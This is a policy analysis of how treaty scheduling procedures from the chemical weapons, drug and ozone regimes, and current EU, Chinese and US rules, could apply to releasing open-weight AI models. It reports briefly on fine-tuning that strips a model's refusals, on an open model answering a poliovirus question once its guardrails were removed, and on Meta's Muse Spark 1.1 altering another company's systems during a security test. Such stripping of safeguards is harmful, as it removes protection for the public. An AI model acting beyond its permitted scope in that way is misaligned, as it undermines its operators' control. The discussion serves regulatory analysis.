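The group works by consensus, so one government can block the whole report, including the parts every government has already accepted. Member states also linked the science body to a mechanism for international cooperation, which brought disputes about funding and export controls into the same negotiation. An AI treaty would do better to establish its scientific body in the founding text and let a large majority update the treaty's schedules, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

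### Where a model differs from a chemical

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, cites the OPCW's Board as an example of how specialists could track the effects of new technology in their own fields. The Board is a good template for advice, but the Convention's schedules and inspections would be harder to adapt to AI.

A chemical's structure is fixed, so a chemist who knows it can check whether the compound belongs to a listed family without testing how poisonous it is. Inspectors cannot determine a model's abilities from its weights in this way, and anyone can change the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release. A digital fingerprint would identify only exact copies. An AI schedule could instead cover every model that reaches a stated level of ability after retraining, and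 treat any version of a listed model as listed until tests show otherwise. The second rule would spare the body from testing thousands of near-copies, but it would also cover some harmless ones, such as a version shrunk to run on a phone.

Inspectors can measure quantities of chemicals, so a government can declare a stockpile and destroy it in front of witnesses. In 2023, the OPCW confirmed that member states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. A single copy of a model's weights, by contrast, can be duplicated for users worldwide, and a developer that deletes its own copy does not prove that the others are gone. The number of copies someone holds is therefore not evidence of what they intend to do with the model. The closest equivalent to a physical stockpile is the computing equipment used to train the largest models, and several proposals modelled on nuclear inspection are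 based on it.

Changing the Convention's lists is also slow. The Novichok change took 600 days, in which time open-weight models lagging by four to seven months could have caught up with the best closed models of the day three to five times. Even an uncontested change can take almost a year if every stage uses its full time. A slow listing is still useful for nerve agents, which remain dangerous for decades, but an AI model may be out of date before its listing takes effect. This is another reason to list levels of ability instead of individual models, and to bring a duty into force as soon as accredited institutes report that a model has reached a listed level.

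The Convention's transfer rules may be its most useful part to copy. A member state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member state, for a few permitted purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Publishing a model's weights transfers them to everyone at once, including people in countries outside the treaty. An AI treaty that listed a model before release could forbid that transfer or attach conditions to it. After release, it could at most require companies in member countries to stop hosting the files or selling access to the model.

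## How expert findings change duties under the drug and ozone treaties

The United Nations drug conventions and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, both have a standard procedure for turning a scientific assessment into a new legal duty. For drugs, the World Health Organization (WHO) assesses a substance and a commission of 53 governments votes on whether to control it. For the ozone layer, expert panels report on the chemicals that damage it, and governments can then tighten the limits for every member at once. Experts have a stronger position in both systems than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose scientific advisers cannot initiate changes to its schedules of controlled chemicals.

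### The tests a drug has to meet

The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961) deals with drugs that act like opium, cocaine or cannabis. The United Nations' *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) extended control to newer drugs, such as amphetamine-type stimulants. Each treaty sorts drugs into four schedules, which carry different duties on matters such as licensing, trade and record-keeping. Any member state, or WHO itself, can propose adding, moving or removing a substance. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a group of independent specialists, then reviews the evidence. According to WHO, it considers a drug's chemistry and toxicity, how people use it, the risk of dependence and its medical value.

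Under the 1961 test, WHO must find that a substance is open to similar abuse and has similar ill effects to drugs already in Schedule I or II, or that it can be converted into one of them. Schedule IV, the strictest, includes only Schedule I drugs that are particularly liable to abuse and harm and have no substantial medical advantage to offset that risk.

The 1971 test has two parts. First, the substance must either be able to cause dependence along with effects such as hallucinations or disturbed movement, thinking or mood, or resemble a listed substance in its abuse and ill effects. Second, there must be enough evidence that people are abusing it, or are likely to, on a scale that creates a public health and social problem.

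For open-weight models, the word "likely" would matter a great deal, since evidence of actual misuse appears only after release. The 1961 comparison would be quicker to apply. An AI treaty could cover a new model if, once retrained, it performed as well on agreed tests as a model already on the schedule, and nobody would have to prove the danger again. But any mistake about the first model would carry over to later ones.

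A third drug convention, from 1988, covers the ingredients people use to make drugs. Its expert body must also consider how important an ingredient's lawful uses are and how easily drug makers could switch to another. The second question is similar to asking about marginal risk, because controlling one ingredient achieves little if a substitute is readily available.

### How far WHO's findings bind governments

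The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs makes the final decision, but its options depend on the treaty, as the UN Office on Drugs and Crime explains in *Scheduling Procedures Under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020). Under the 1961 Convention, the Commission can only accept or reject the change that WHO recommends. A UN transcript from March 2026 records that the Commission had nothing to decide when WHO recommended leaving coca leaf in Schedule I.

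Under the 1971 Convention, WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", so the Commission must accept those findings and cannot rely on rival medical opinions. It may still choose a different schedule or refuse to control the substance for economic, social, legal or administrative reasons.

The 1971 division of work would suit an AI treaty better. The assessment body's finding that a retrained model had reached a stated level of ability would be final, and governments would decide how to respond. A government that wanted to protect its own developer would have to argue openly about costs instead of disputing the test, though it might still try to influence who sat on the body.

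A change under the 1961 Convention needs a simple majority of the members who vote for or against. A change under the 1971 Convention needs two-thirds of all members, or 36 of 53, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Decisions under the 1961 Convention bind each state on the day it receives notice, while those under the 1971 Convention take full effect 180 days after the notice goes out.

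Any member state can ask the UN Economic and Social Council to review a decision, within 90 days under the 1961 Convention and 180 days under the 1971 one. The Council may confirm, change or reverse the decision, which remains in effect during the review.

The 1971 Convention also lets a state opt out of some controls on a newly listed substance if it gives notice within the 180 days that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying them all. It must still meet a minimum, which for a Schedule I substance includes licences, prescriptions, trade controls, statistics and penalties. An AI treaty could safely offer a similar option for lesser duties such as record-keeping, but not for duties on publication, because weights released in one country can be downloaded in others.

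### The cannabis vote of December 2020

WHO began a review of cannabis on 2 December 2016, according to *CND monitor* (2022), and sent eight recommendations to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs in January 2019. Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs approves WHO recommendation removing cannabis* reports that the Commission postponed its decision that March, partly because the United States and other members objected. The Commission postponed it again a year later, citing the complexity of the recommendations as one reason in its *2020 CND Decision 63-14* (2020). It voted on 2 December 2020, four years after the review began.

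Cannabis was then in both Schedule I and Schedule IV. WHO accepted that it can cause dependence and raises the risk of mental illness, but found no evidence that it was as harmful as other Schedule IV drugs, such as heroin. Several countries had also authorised cannabis medicines for conditions such as epilepsy and nausea from chemotherapy. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Implementation of the international drug control treaties* (2020) records the votes.

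| WHO's recommendation | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV | 27 | 25 | 1 |
| Add dronabinol (THC), the main psychoactive ingredient, to Schedule I of the 1961 Convention | 23 | 28 | 2 |
| Remove extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 |
| Exempt preparations that are mainly cannabidiol, with at most 0.2% THC | 6 | 43 | 4 |

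Only the first passed. The other four recommendations depended on the one about dronabinol, so when that one was rejected, five of the eight failed. Cannabis also stayed in Schedule I, and UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020) explains that it therefore remained under all the controls of the 1961 Convention.

If one government had changed sides on the first recommendation, the vote would have been tied. Under the 1971 rule, it would have fallen nine votes short. The United States, Britain, India and every European Union member on the Commission except Hungary voted in favour. China, Russia, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria were among those that voted against. The United States then opposed the recommendation on dronabinol, although the same committee had made it.

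These counts do not measure how many governments doubted WHO's science, because a state could agree that dronabinol is about as open to abuse as cannabis and still dislike the legal consequences of moving it from one treaty to another. WHO said that cannabidiol has no psychoactive effect and no potential for abuse, but conceded that some states might struggle to measure such small traces of THC. An AI treaty's thresholds would have the same weakness if only a few members could run the tests.

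Scheduling less familiar drugs usually causes less dispute. In March 2025 the Commission added several substances to the schedules, including the muscle relaxant carisoprodol (UNODC, 2025). A popular open-weight model would probably resemble cannabis more than these drugs, because millions of people would use it lawfully and governments would already have taken sides.

The voting rule has at least kept the system working when relations between states are bad. IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), by a network of drug policy organisations, reports that every resolution at the Commission's 2025 and 2026 sessions went to a vote, after a long tradition of consensus. Scheduling never depended on consensus. By contrast, a single state can still block the working group on the Biological Weapons Convention.

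### How the ozone treaty tightens its own limits

The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of certain chemicals each country may make and use. Since 1990, members have had to reassess those limits at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, they convene expert panels, which have a year to report. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third technology and costs. The third panel advises on whether industry has workable substitutes, which tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities do not address.

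After an assessment, members can change the ozone treaty's duties in two ways. An adjustment tightens the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. Members must receive any proposal six months before the meeting that decides on it. They must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt the proposal by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

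Under the original voting rule, the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest users could together block a change. The London Amendment of 1990, published by the UN's environment programme (UNEP), replaced this rule with the double majority. A rule weighted by AI production would give the United States and China similar power to block changes to an AI treaty. Requiring a majority both of countries with leading AI developers and of those without would be fairer, though the first group is so small that two or three governments could still block a decision.

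### The 2007 adjustment

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are refrigerants and foam-making chemicals that industry adopted as a temporary replacement for more damaging ones. Before 2007, developed countries had until 2030 to stop using them and developing countries had until 2040. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) records that the technology panel recommended a faster phase-out and that members considered six proposals at their meeting in Montreal. On the last evening, they agreed by consensus to the new cuts set out in UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*.

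| By | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 75% | |
| 2013 | | freeze at the 2009–2010 average |
| 2015 | 90% | 10% |
| 2020 | 99.5% | 35% |
| 2025 | | 67.5% |
| 2030 | 100% | 97.5%, averaged over ten years |
| 2040 | | 100% |

The small amounts that remained were mainly for servicing existing equipment. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Montreal Adjustment* put the resulting cut in developing countries' HCFC emissions at 58%.

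The experts' findings set the direction of the change, but governments negotiated the figures. The panel's report had not covered the cost-effectiveness of the alternatives, and Kuwait called a faster schedule unrealistic. Developing countries accepted deeper cuts in return for a later baseline. They also obtained a promise that the treaty's fund, to which richer countries contribute, would pay their agreed extra costs. China had warned of economic harm but committed to the targets. Countries that rely on cheap open-weight models would probably expect something similar from an AI treaty, such as subsidised access to other models.

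### Exemptions

Some users may have no good substitute when a ban takes effect, so the Montreal Protocol lets members allow a limited amount of the banned substance for uses they agree are essential. A government nominates the use, the technology panel and its specialist committees review the request, and the members decide the amount. In 2007 they allowed the European Union 200 tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for asthma inhalers and similar devices, Russia 212 and the United States 282. They also urged manufacturers' governments to show progress towards inhalers without CFCs.

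Methyl bromide, which farmers use to fumigate soil, has a separate exemption for "critical" uses with no technically or economically feasible alternative. Members disagreed so strongly about it in 2003 that they called an extra meeting the next year. The exempted amount later fell from more than 16,000 tonnes in 2005 to just over 4,600, according to UNEP's *Governments Agree to Accelerated "Freeze and Phase-out" of Ozone and Climate-Damaging Chemicals* (2007). Annual review evidently helped to shrink the exemption.

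An AI treaty could use the same process, but it could not set limits in tonnes. The nearest equivalent would be to let a developer give the weights of a restricted model to named hospitals or laboratories that agreed to keep them secure. Each extra copy would increase the chance of a leak, so the number of holders would matter more than how heavily they used the model.

### The four procedures compared

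The two drug conventions and the two kinds of ozone decision are four different possible models for an AI treaty. The last row divides each duration by the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimate of the capability lag, which was four to seven months.

| | 1961 drug listing | 1971 drug listing | Ozone adjustment | Ozone amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | a member state or WHO | a member state or WHO | a member state, after regular expert assessments | a member state, after regular expert assessments |
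| Evidence | similarity to a listed drug | harmful effects, and actual or likely abuse | panel reports on science, technology and costs | panel reports on science, technology and costs |
| Who decides | simple majority of those voting | 36 of 53 governments | consensus, or two-thirds with a double majority | members adopt it, then each ratifies |
| Can a state opt out? | no | partly | no | yes, by not ratifying |
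| Typical time | 5 months | 10 to 11 months | 14 months | more than 2 years |
| Capability lags | about 1 | 1.5 to 2.6 | 2 to 3.5 | at least 3.4 to 6 |

The drug figures come from the latest round. WHO's committee met from 20 to 22 October 2025, and the Commission voted on 10 March 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, 139 days after the meeting ended. The 1971 Convention then adds 180 days.

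The ozone figure covers the period from the last date for proposals, in March 2007, to 14 May 2008, when the *Notification of the Partial Amendment of Matters Provided by the Law* (2008), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, put the HCFC adjustment into national rules. About eight months of that period came after the members' decision. Two earlier adjustments also took about eight months from adoption to legal effect. Members adopted the first in June 1990 and it took effect in March 1991, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol. They adopted the second in December 1995 and it took effect in August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

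The amendment added the chemical bromochloromethane. Members agreed to it in Beijing in December 1999, and it entered into force in 2002, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

All these figures understate how long the treaties take, because they leave out the time before the experts meet or a government makes a proposal. The Commission usually decides on drugs once a year. If a new danger can appear on any date, the average wait for an annual vote is six months, which by itself uses up most or all of the capability lag. The cannabis review took four years, seven to twelve times as long as the lag.

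For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June 2026 and was public by early November. If a government had issued a warning in June and an AI treaty had followed the latest drug timetable, the experts would have met in October and governments would have voted in March 2027, four months after the model was public. Under the ozone timetable, governments could have decided in December 2026 at the earliest, and the duty would have begun around August 2027.

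Drug control has also fallen behind because it handles substances one at a time. The UN's early warning system has recorded 1,444 new psychoactive substances (UNODC, 2026), and WHO recommended three of them for scheduling in its latest round. Developers and hobbyists can produce altered models far faster than chemists produce new drugs, which strengthens the case for listing levels of ability instead of named models.

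### Provisional listing

Under the 1961 Convention, the Commission can order all members to treat a substance temporarily as a Schedule I drug while WHO is still assessing it. The 1971 Convention is weaker on this point, since it only requires states to consider applying controls early.

An AI treaty could use provisional listing to hold back a model's weights when early tests suggest danger. This would work only if developers had to notify the assessment body before release, and if someone could order the hold between meetings. The procedure of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs would be too slow for this because its members must vote in person, but a small standing committee could act within days.

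The hold should lapse after perhaps 60 days unless a second institute reproduces the finding. A mistaken hold would cost the developer sales and keep a useful model from hospitals and researchers. A government might also try to use a hold against a foreign competitor. The harm in both cases would be real but temporary, since the hold would lapse without a second finding.

### Delegated decisions

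Governments could save more time by voting on the rules in advance and letting experts assess individual models. The treaty would define the levels of ability and the duties attached to each. The assessment body would decide only whether a model had reached a level, and the duties would follow automatically. Governments could still overturn the finding, but the duties would apply during their review, as under the drug conventions.

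Listing a drug under the 1971 Convention takes a two-thirds vote, so 18 of the 53 voting governments can prevent it by voting against it or abstaining. If overturning an expert finding required the same majority, 18 governments could instead keep the finding in place. Many states would hesitate to give scientists that much influence. The best argument for this change is that governments can lift a restriction later but cannot recall published weights.

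| Step | Drug and ozone treaties | Possible rule for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a proposal | six months for an ozone adjustment | none, if the treaty already covers the level of ability |
| Expert assessment | scheduled meetings or four-year cycles | accredited institutes report within three weeks |
| Wait for a decision | up to a year | provisional hold within days |
| Confirmation | a vote by governments | a second institute reproduces the result within 60 days |
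| Start of the duty | at once, or after about six months | at once |
| Appeal | up to 90 or 180 days to request one | the same, with the duty in force |

On this timetable, a final decision would come less than three months after testing starts, which is shorter than the lowest estimate of the lag. Governments need the usual six months partly to change their own rules, so an immediate start would require each member to pass a law in advance that applied automatically to any model the body listed.

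Some steps should stay slow, including changes to the ability levels or the duties attached to them, which would affect whole industries. Six months' notice and a vote by governments seem reasonable for such changes. Adding a new kind of danger would probably need an amendment. The ozone treaty's members needed one in 2016 to limit hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced ozone-damaging chemicals but warm the climate, and the first limits did not apply until 2019.

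Slow ratification can also leave gaps for years. By September 2007, nearly eight years after members agreed to the Beijing Amendment, 59 of the 191 had not ratified it. For open-weight models, one developer in a country that had not ratified could defeat a restriction. It would therefore be better for an AI treaty to define the dangers broadly at the start, so that later changes could be made through adjustments that bind every member.

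## European, Chinese and American rules on releasing weights

A treaty on open-weight models would take effect through its members' own laws, as the drug and ozone treaties do. The European Union, China and the United States have begun to make rules on powerful models, and they treat open release differently. The EU imposes extra duties on the developer of any model trained with enough computing power, even if the weights are open. China has proposed export licences for its largest and best models, but would grant them automatically for an open release. The US government apparently leaves open-weight models out of its main safety review. None of the three automatically bars a developer from publishing a model because of a particular test result.

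### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

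A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the class after considering factors such as its benchmark results, number of parameters and number of business users.

| Duty of the developer | Open model below the line | Open model above it |
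|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | yes | yes |
| Technical documents for regulators and for firms that build on the model | no | yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | no | yes |
| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | no | yes |
| Report serious incidents | no | yes |
| Protect the model against theft and tampering | no | yes |

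The exemptions in the middle column are for models released under a free and open-source licence. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it restricts commercial use or limits the number of users. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot seeks a share of revenue from outside companies that run its models. Models released on such terms would probably not qualify for the exemption, even if they were below the threshold.

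For open weights, the duty to protect a model against theft matters mainly before release, because anyone can download the model afterwards. The duty to test matters more, but the Act sets no pass mark. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Under the code, they should go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and one suggested precaution is to withhold the weights at first. Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must therefore test it, but the developer is the first to judge the results.

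Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so most retrained versions are exempt. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. Reaching it would cost nearly $6 million if a rented chip costs $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, and even the worst-case fine-tuning that OpenAI considered could fall below the threshold.

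### From a qualified alert to a recall

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel can start a case by sending a "qualified alert", which gives it more initiative than the OPCW's scientific advisers have. Articles 90 to 93 and Article 101 set out what can follow.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Alert | The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. It sends the facts and its reasons to the AI Office. |
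| Information | The Commission informs a board of member states and may demand documents from the developer. |
| Classification | If the model is not yet in the systemic-risk class, the Commission may put it there. |
| Evaluation | The AI Office may test the model or appoint independent experts, including panel members. It may demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. |
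| Dialogue | The developer may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. |
| Measures | The Commission may ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. |
| Penalty | A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |

The panel needs only a reasoned suspicion to issue an alert, so it can rely on published tests such as the British ones. But the Commission may decline to act at any stage, and the Act sets no deadline for responding to an alert. The Commission also does not have to accept the panel's findings, whereas the 1971 drug treaty requires governments to accept WHO's medical findings even if they reject its recommendation.

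The Act defines recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, as returning them to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling their use. Article 93 applies the term to models without explaining how a developer could recall a file that it no longer controls. Moonshot, for example, could delete its own copies from public libraries, stop selling access, warn users and ask other hosts to remove theirs. These steps would probably keep most European companies from using the model, but they would not remove private copies. Article 93 is addressed to developers, so the Commission would probably need another legal basis to compel a library such as Hugging Face to remove altered versions.

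A restriction could achieve much more if it came before the weights were public. Offering a model in the EU through an interface already counts as placing it on the market, so the Commission's powers can apply while the weights are still private. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available this way for about twelve days before its weights were released. That would hardly be enough time for an alert, a demand for documents, an evaluation and a dialogue, unless the AI Office had begun work when the developer notified it during training.

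The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay separate rules on high-risk uses of AI. The proposal would not change the 10^25 threshold or the treatment of open models.

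### China's talks with developers

The Chinese government had to weigh its policy of promoting open models against the risk that others would misuse them. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters reported in early July that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, up to a ban on public release. Nine days after that report, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, and in the same speech called for monitoring and emergency response systems.

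The talks began in June and also involved China's state planning agency, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Some proposals were mild, such as registration for basic tools.

Webster offers several reasons why Beijing had not stopped open releases by August. Open models win foreign users and goodwill, and they help start-ups attract money and talent despite scarce chips. China was also already vulnerable to foreign hackers. American developers usually reach a new level of ability first, so Chinese officials may expect to see a danger in time to block the next open release. This last reason has weakened, since K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model within five months.

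### The draft export list of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025) explains that technologies on the list are either prohibited, meaning nobody may export them, or restricted, meaning exporting them requires a licence.

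The draft uses three tests for large models. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists them as training with 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten in certain assessments of performance, use or efficiency. The draft does not identify the rankings, so a developer cannot be sure whether its model is covered until the ministries do.

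The draft would restrict open release less than the July talks suggested. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that a developer that open-sources AI technology would get an automatic licence, in most cases as soon as it files the form.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model | automatic licence |
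| Exports technology that is already public | no control |
| Sells foreigners access through an interface, website or app | no control |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines | licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | automatic licence is possible |
| Exports AI technology for finding software flaws | licence, automatic if open-sourced |
| Exports AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code | prohibited |

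Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the size limit but was already public. The proposal did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model of the year, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

The last two rows come closest to a rule about dangerous capability, but they are hard to apply to a general model. A model that can find a flaw can often help write the code that exploits it. Its developer could not publish it at all if the ministries treated it as technology for generating malicious code, but would get a licence automatically if they treated it as a tool for finding flaws. The ministry's explanation does not cover how officials would choose, and does not make a licence depend on a safety test.

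Until the revised list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register certain transfers, including licences for use abroad. This requirement could cover published weights, because an open licence permits use abroad. But the registration form requires the recipient, destination country and expected price, which exporters cannot sensibly give for files that anyone can download for free.

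In an October article, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. That reading is fair even though the licence is automatic, because developers would have to file before publishing. Officials would then know about releases in advance and could later make the licence conditional.

The draft also serves commercial aims. EconoTimes quotes the consultant Alfredo Montufar-Helu, who sees a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. The same package also restricts solar-panel technology. So other governments could not treat a model's inclusion on this list as a finding that it is dangerous.

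### The American review that leaves out open weights

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced AI models. Few details are public, but *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies against restrictions on Chinese open models. CAISI can still test open-weight models, as it did with Kimi K3, but developers have no duty to act on the results.

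Supporters of the exclusion argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. They add that a ban would stop law-abiding American companies while criminals downloaded the files elsewhere. Open models also let small firms compete without paying a large developer for access.

MacCarthy replies that users can weaken closed models' safeguards too, and that governments ban many things that criminals still obtain. An American ban could cover Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would make a dangerous model much less convenient to get. MacCarthy cites Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta then planned to publish the weights of that model's successor. It would be odd to drop the review for an open release, because nobody can reverse it.

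The argument about removable safeguards is correct about refusals, but it does not count against testing what a model can do after retraining. That test is more useful for an open model than for a closed one. MacCarthy's case for a ban after publication is less convincing, because one skilled group with a private copy can cause serious harm. MacCarthy also describes an open model that answered a question about making poliovirus after its guardrails were removed. This shows that the model no longer refused, but not that its answer would have worked.

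### American export controls and bills

The US government has been stricter with closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. NCUSCR's *Open or Closed* describes the rule as the first US export control on a frontier model itself rather than on chips. The government later lifted the rule.

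An earlier rule had drawn the same distinction. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, the rule excluded models whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In both cases, developers that kept control of their models faced a heavier burden than those that released the weights.

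Some members of Congress have proposed going much further.

| Bill | What it would do about open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act, 2024 | could have let the government stop American developers from publishing weights | lapsed in January 2025 |
| Senator Hawley's bill on decoupling from China, 2025 | ban imports of models from China and exports to it, including open ones | lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
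| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | require federal testing above 10^26 operations before deployment, including open release | lapses in January 2027 unless passed |

Just Security reports that supporters of the ENFORCE Act cited Chinese military researchers' use of a Llama model. Such export controls apply only to American developers, and most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. Hawley's bill would cover Chinese models through its import ban, but that would only keep Americans from using a model and would not stop an attacker in a third country. Only the Risk Evaluation Act would tie an open release to testing. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that also covered open models, but the governor vetoed it after what Just Security describes as an intense backlash.

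### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations in training. Developers can estimate the number with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights at a time, which keeps their active parameter count low. The table applies the formula to the developers' published figures.

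| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

Llama is above the European threshold. The other two models are well below it, although both outperformed Llama on most of the benchmarks their developers reported. None of the three reaches either of the Chinese draft's size limits. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 33 trillion training tokens to cross 10^25 operations and about 333 trillion to cross 10^26. The higher limit would therefore miss many efficient models, which may be why the Chinese draft also uses total parameters and rankings.

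Compute thresholds also miss small biological design models and skills a model gains from better tools. They cover some large models that are no longer dangerous by current standards. Their great advantage is that a developer knows how much compute a model will use before training ends, so a duty can begin before release, at almost no cost to the regulator.

A capability threshold is based directly on the abilities the treaty would address, so it can cover an efficient model and exempt a large, weak one. But fully testing a model the size of Kimi K3 could cost about $2 million and still miss an ability, and developers will dispute results near the threshold.

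The Chinese top-ten test is easier to apply because it uses existing rankings, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is. Ten models always qualify, however harmless or dangerous they are. If newer models push one down to eleventh place, it may leave the list without having become any safer. The EU's definition has a milder form of the same fault because it compares each model with the most advanced ones of the day.

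| | Compute | Ranking | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | large training runs | popular or leading models | models that can do a specified dangerous task |
| Misses | efficient models, better tools | dangerous models outside the top group | abilities that testers did not find |
| Known before release? | yes | rarely | only if testers get early access |
| Cost to apply | very low | low | high |

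Compute limits and capability tests work better together. Suppose developers release 200 notable models in a year and a full test costs $2 million. Testing them all would cost $400 million. If a compute limit and a short automated test narrowed the list to 20, full tests would cost $40 million, and the automated test would catch some efficient models below the compute limit. Developers would have to give notice and submit a model based on its compute, but any restriction would depend on the results of the full test.

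### Where the definitions agree and conflict

All three governments have used a count of training operations as a threshold, and China's draft sets it at 10^26, as the American proposals do. Sharing this measure is useful because developers already record it. The definitions differ on which actions by a developer trigger a rule.

| Question | European Union | China's draft | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
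| What act matters? | placing a model on the EU market | moving restricted technology out of China | exporting to a foreign person |
| Does access through an interface count? | yes | no | yes, in the June 2026 order |
| Are published weights covered? | yes | no, once they are public | no, under the January 2025 rule |
| What does openness change? | fewer duties below the threshold, none removed above it | an automatic licence | apparent exclusion from review |

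The three sets of rules treat Kimi K3.1 Pro differently. If its training used more than 10^25 operations, which seems likely given its size, Moonshot must notify the EU, test the model and report incidents. Under the Chinese draft, the same release would need only an automatic licence. The American review apparently does not cover it.

The conflict over interfaces is the more awkward one for a treaty. China's draft would leave foreign access through an interface unrestricted but require at least a form when weights leave the country, which fits, since only the transfer of weights is irreversible. The American order did nearly the opposite, restricting hosted access but not published models. A treaty that borrowed the word "export" from either country would carry over this disagreement. "Making weights available for public download" would be a clearer trigger, because it describes the same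 act in all three jurisdictions and applies before the files become public.

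## Proposed AI treaties and the duties they could place on open release

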